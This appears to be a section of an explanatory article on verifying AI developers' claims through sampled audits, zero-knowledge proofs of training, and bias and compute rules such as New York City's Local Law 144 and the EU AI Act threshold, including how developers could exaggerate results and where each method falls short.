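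Suppose a developer claims that its model answers 80% of questions correctly, while the true figure is 78%. An auditor working alone would have to evaluate about 4,500 answers to distinguish the two figures with 95% confidence. If the developer instead has to report its result for each of 20,000 randomly chosen questions, the true score on those questions will be close to 78%, so the developer must misreport about 400 results to reach 80%. An auditor who rechecks 150 results at random will miss all the false ones with probability 0.98^150, or about 5%. In general, detecting an exaggeration of size g requires the developer to evaluate a number of answers proportional to 1/g² and the auditor to recheck a number proportional to 1/g.

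The questions must come from a source that the developer does not control. If a public program can generate them, they can be chosen by a lottery draw held after the developer has fixed the model. The developer then evaluates the sample once, and any number of auditors can check the same claims. If the questions have to come from real users, the auditor must collect the whole sample. Couteau and colleagues prove that no amount of interaction with the developer can reduce the sample size below the order of 1/g², except possibly for rates close to 0 or 1.

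Generated questions make the audit cheaper, but the result then applies only to generated questions. Suppose that no event is more than 2 percentage points more or less likely among real questions than among generated ones. An overall rate then carries over to real use with an error of at most 2 points. For a group that makes up 10% of the generated questions, however, the bound on the error is

2 × 0.02 / (0.10 − 0.02) = 0.5,

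or 50 points. A certificate could therefore be accurate about average users and nearly worthless for a minority.

Disagreement about what counts as harmful creates another limit. If the developer's and the auditor's judges may disagree on up to 3% of answers, no protocol can reliably expose an exaggeration of less than 6 percentage points. This matters for safety claims because a developer may want to show that only 1% of its model's answers are harmful, a figure much smaller than that margin. Clearer instructions for the judges would help more than better cryptography.

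Couteau and colleagues assume that the model does not change during the audit. A developer whose model is secret could break this assumption by using a different model to answer the auditor's questions. The commitment in zkLLMPoT could prevent this if the developer also proved that the committed model had produced each rechecked answer. Couteau and colleagues see connecting their work with such methods as one of the most important directions for research.

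Even with a combined system, people would still have to choose the test. The system would prove a rate under the chosen labels and judging rule for one fixed version of the model, so the developer would need a new certificate after every update. A developer could also commit to twenty versions, have all of them audited, and publish only the best result. Liang and colleagues warn that their certificates are evidence about one specific property, not a general guarantee of safety or of where a model came from.

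### Proofs about training

Some questions concern the training itself, such as how much computing power a developer used and on which data. In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, proposed a way to answer them for the largest models:

1. Before training, the developer publishes hashes of the training procedure, the data and the starting weights.
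2. During training, it publishes hashes of selected intermediate values at every step. Devices belonging to the auditor record hashes of the traffic between the developer's machines.
3. The auditor picks steps to challenge. The developer reruns them from stored weights and proves in zero-knowledge that the results match both sets of hashes.

Without the auditor's devices, the developer could invent a consistent set of hashes for a computation that never took place. Unlike most systems for language models, this one would check the floating-point arithmetic that the chips perform, so the developer must make its programs round the same way on every run. In tests with a 7-billion-weight model on eight GPUs, consistent rounding made training 1.6% to 8.2% slower.

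Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that the developer's extra cost would be 2% to 10% of the training budget, excluding the cost of producing the proofs. An earlier estimate for zero-knowledge proofs of training put the overhead at a factor of about 500,000. The new figure is so much lower mainly because the developer would prove only the challenged steps. As with other proofs of a sample, a few isolated false steps would probably go undetected.

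Nobody has built the system yet. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect a proof of concept to take about 36 months and list 13 open problems. The design covers only the first phase of training, and only for dense models, which use all their weights for every token. It would need extensions to cover mixture-of-experts models, reinforcement learning or training spread over several data centres.

If it worked, a developer could prove how much computation a run used, that the data came from the committed collection, and that a specified filter had screened them. The developer could not prove that the collection was lawful to use or that the filter caught what it was meant to. Evidence about one declared run also could not rule out that the developer had trained another model on machines without the auditor's devices.

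### What audit rules ask for

Some legal requirements are exact enough to check with a proof. New York City's Local Law 144 requires a yearly independent bias audit of automated tools that employers use to screen job applicants. The audit's central figure is the impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool selects 24% of women and 30% of men, the ratio for women is 0.8. A zero-knowledge proof could confirm this number without revealing the tool or the applicants' records, but it could not show that the records were complete.

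The European Union's AI Act uses a threshold of about 10²⁵ training operations to identify general-purpose models with systemic risk. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues point out that authorities rely on developers to report their own counts. Once regulators fix a rule for counting operations, a developer could prove that a run exceeded the threshold by proving enough of its steps. Most developers would rather show that they stayed below it, and that proof would have to account for every step from the random starting weights to the finished model. If a rule instead requires a developer's safeguards to be adequate, there is no formula to prove, and an auditor has to judge whether they are.
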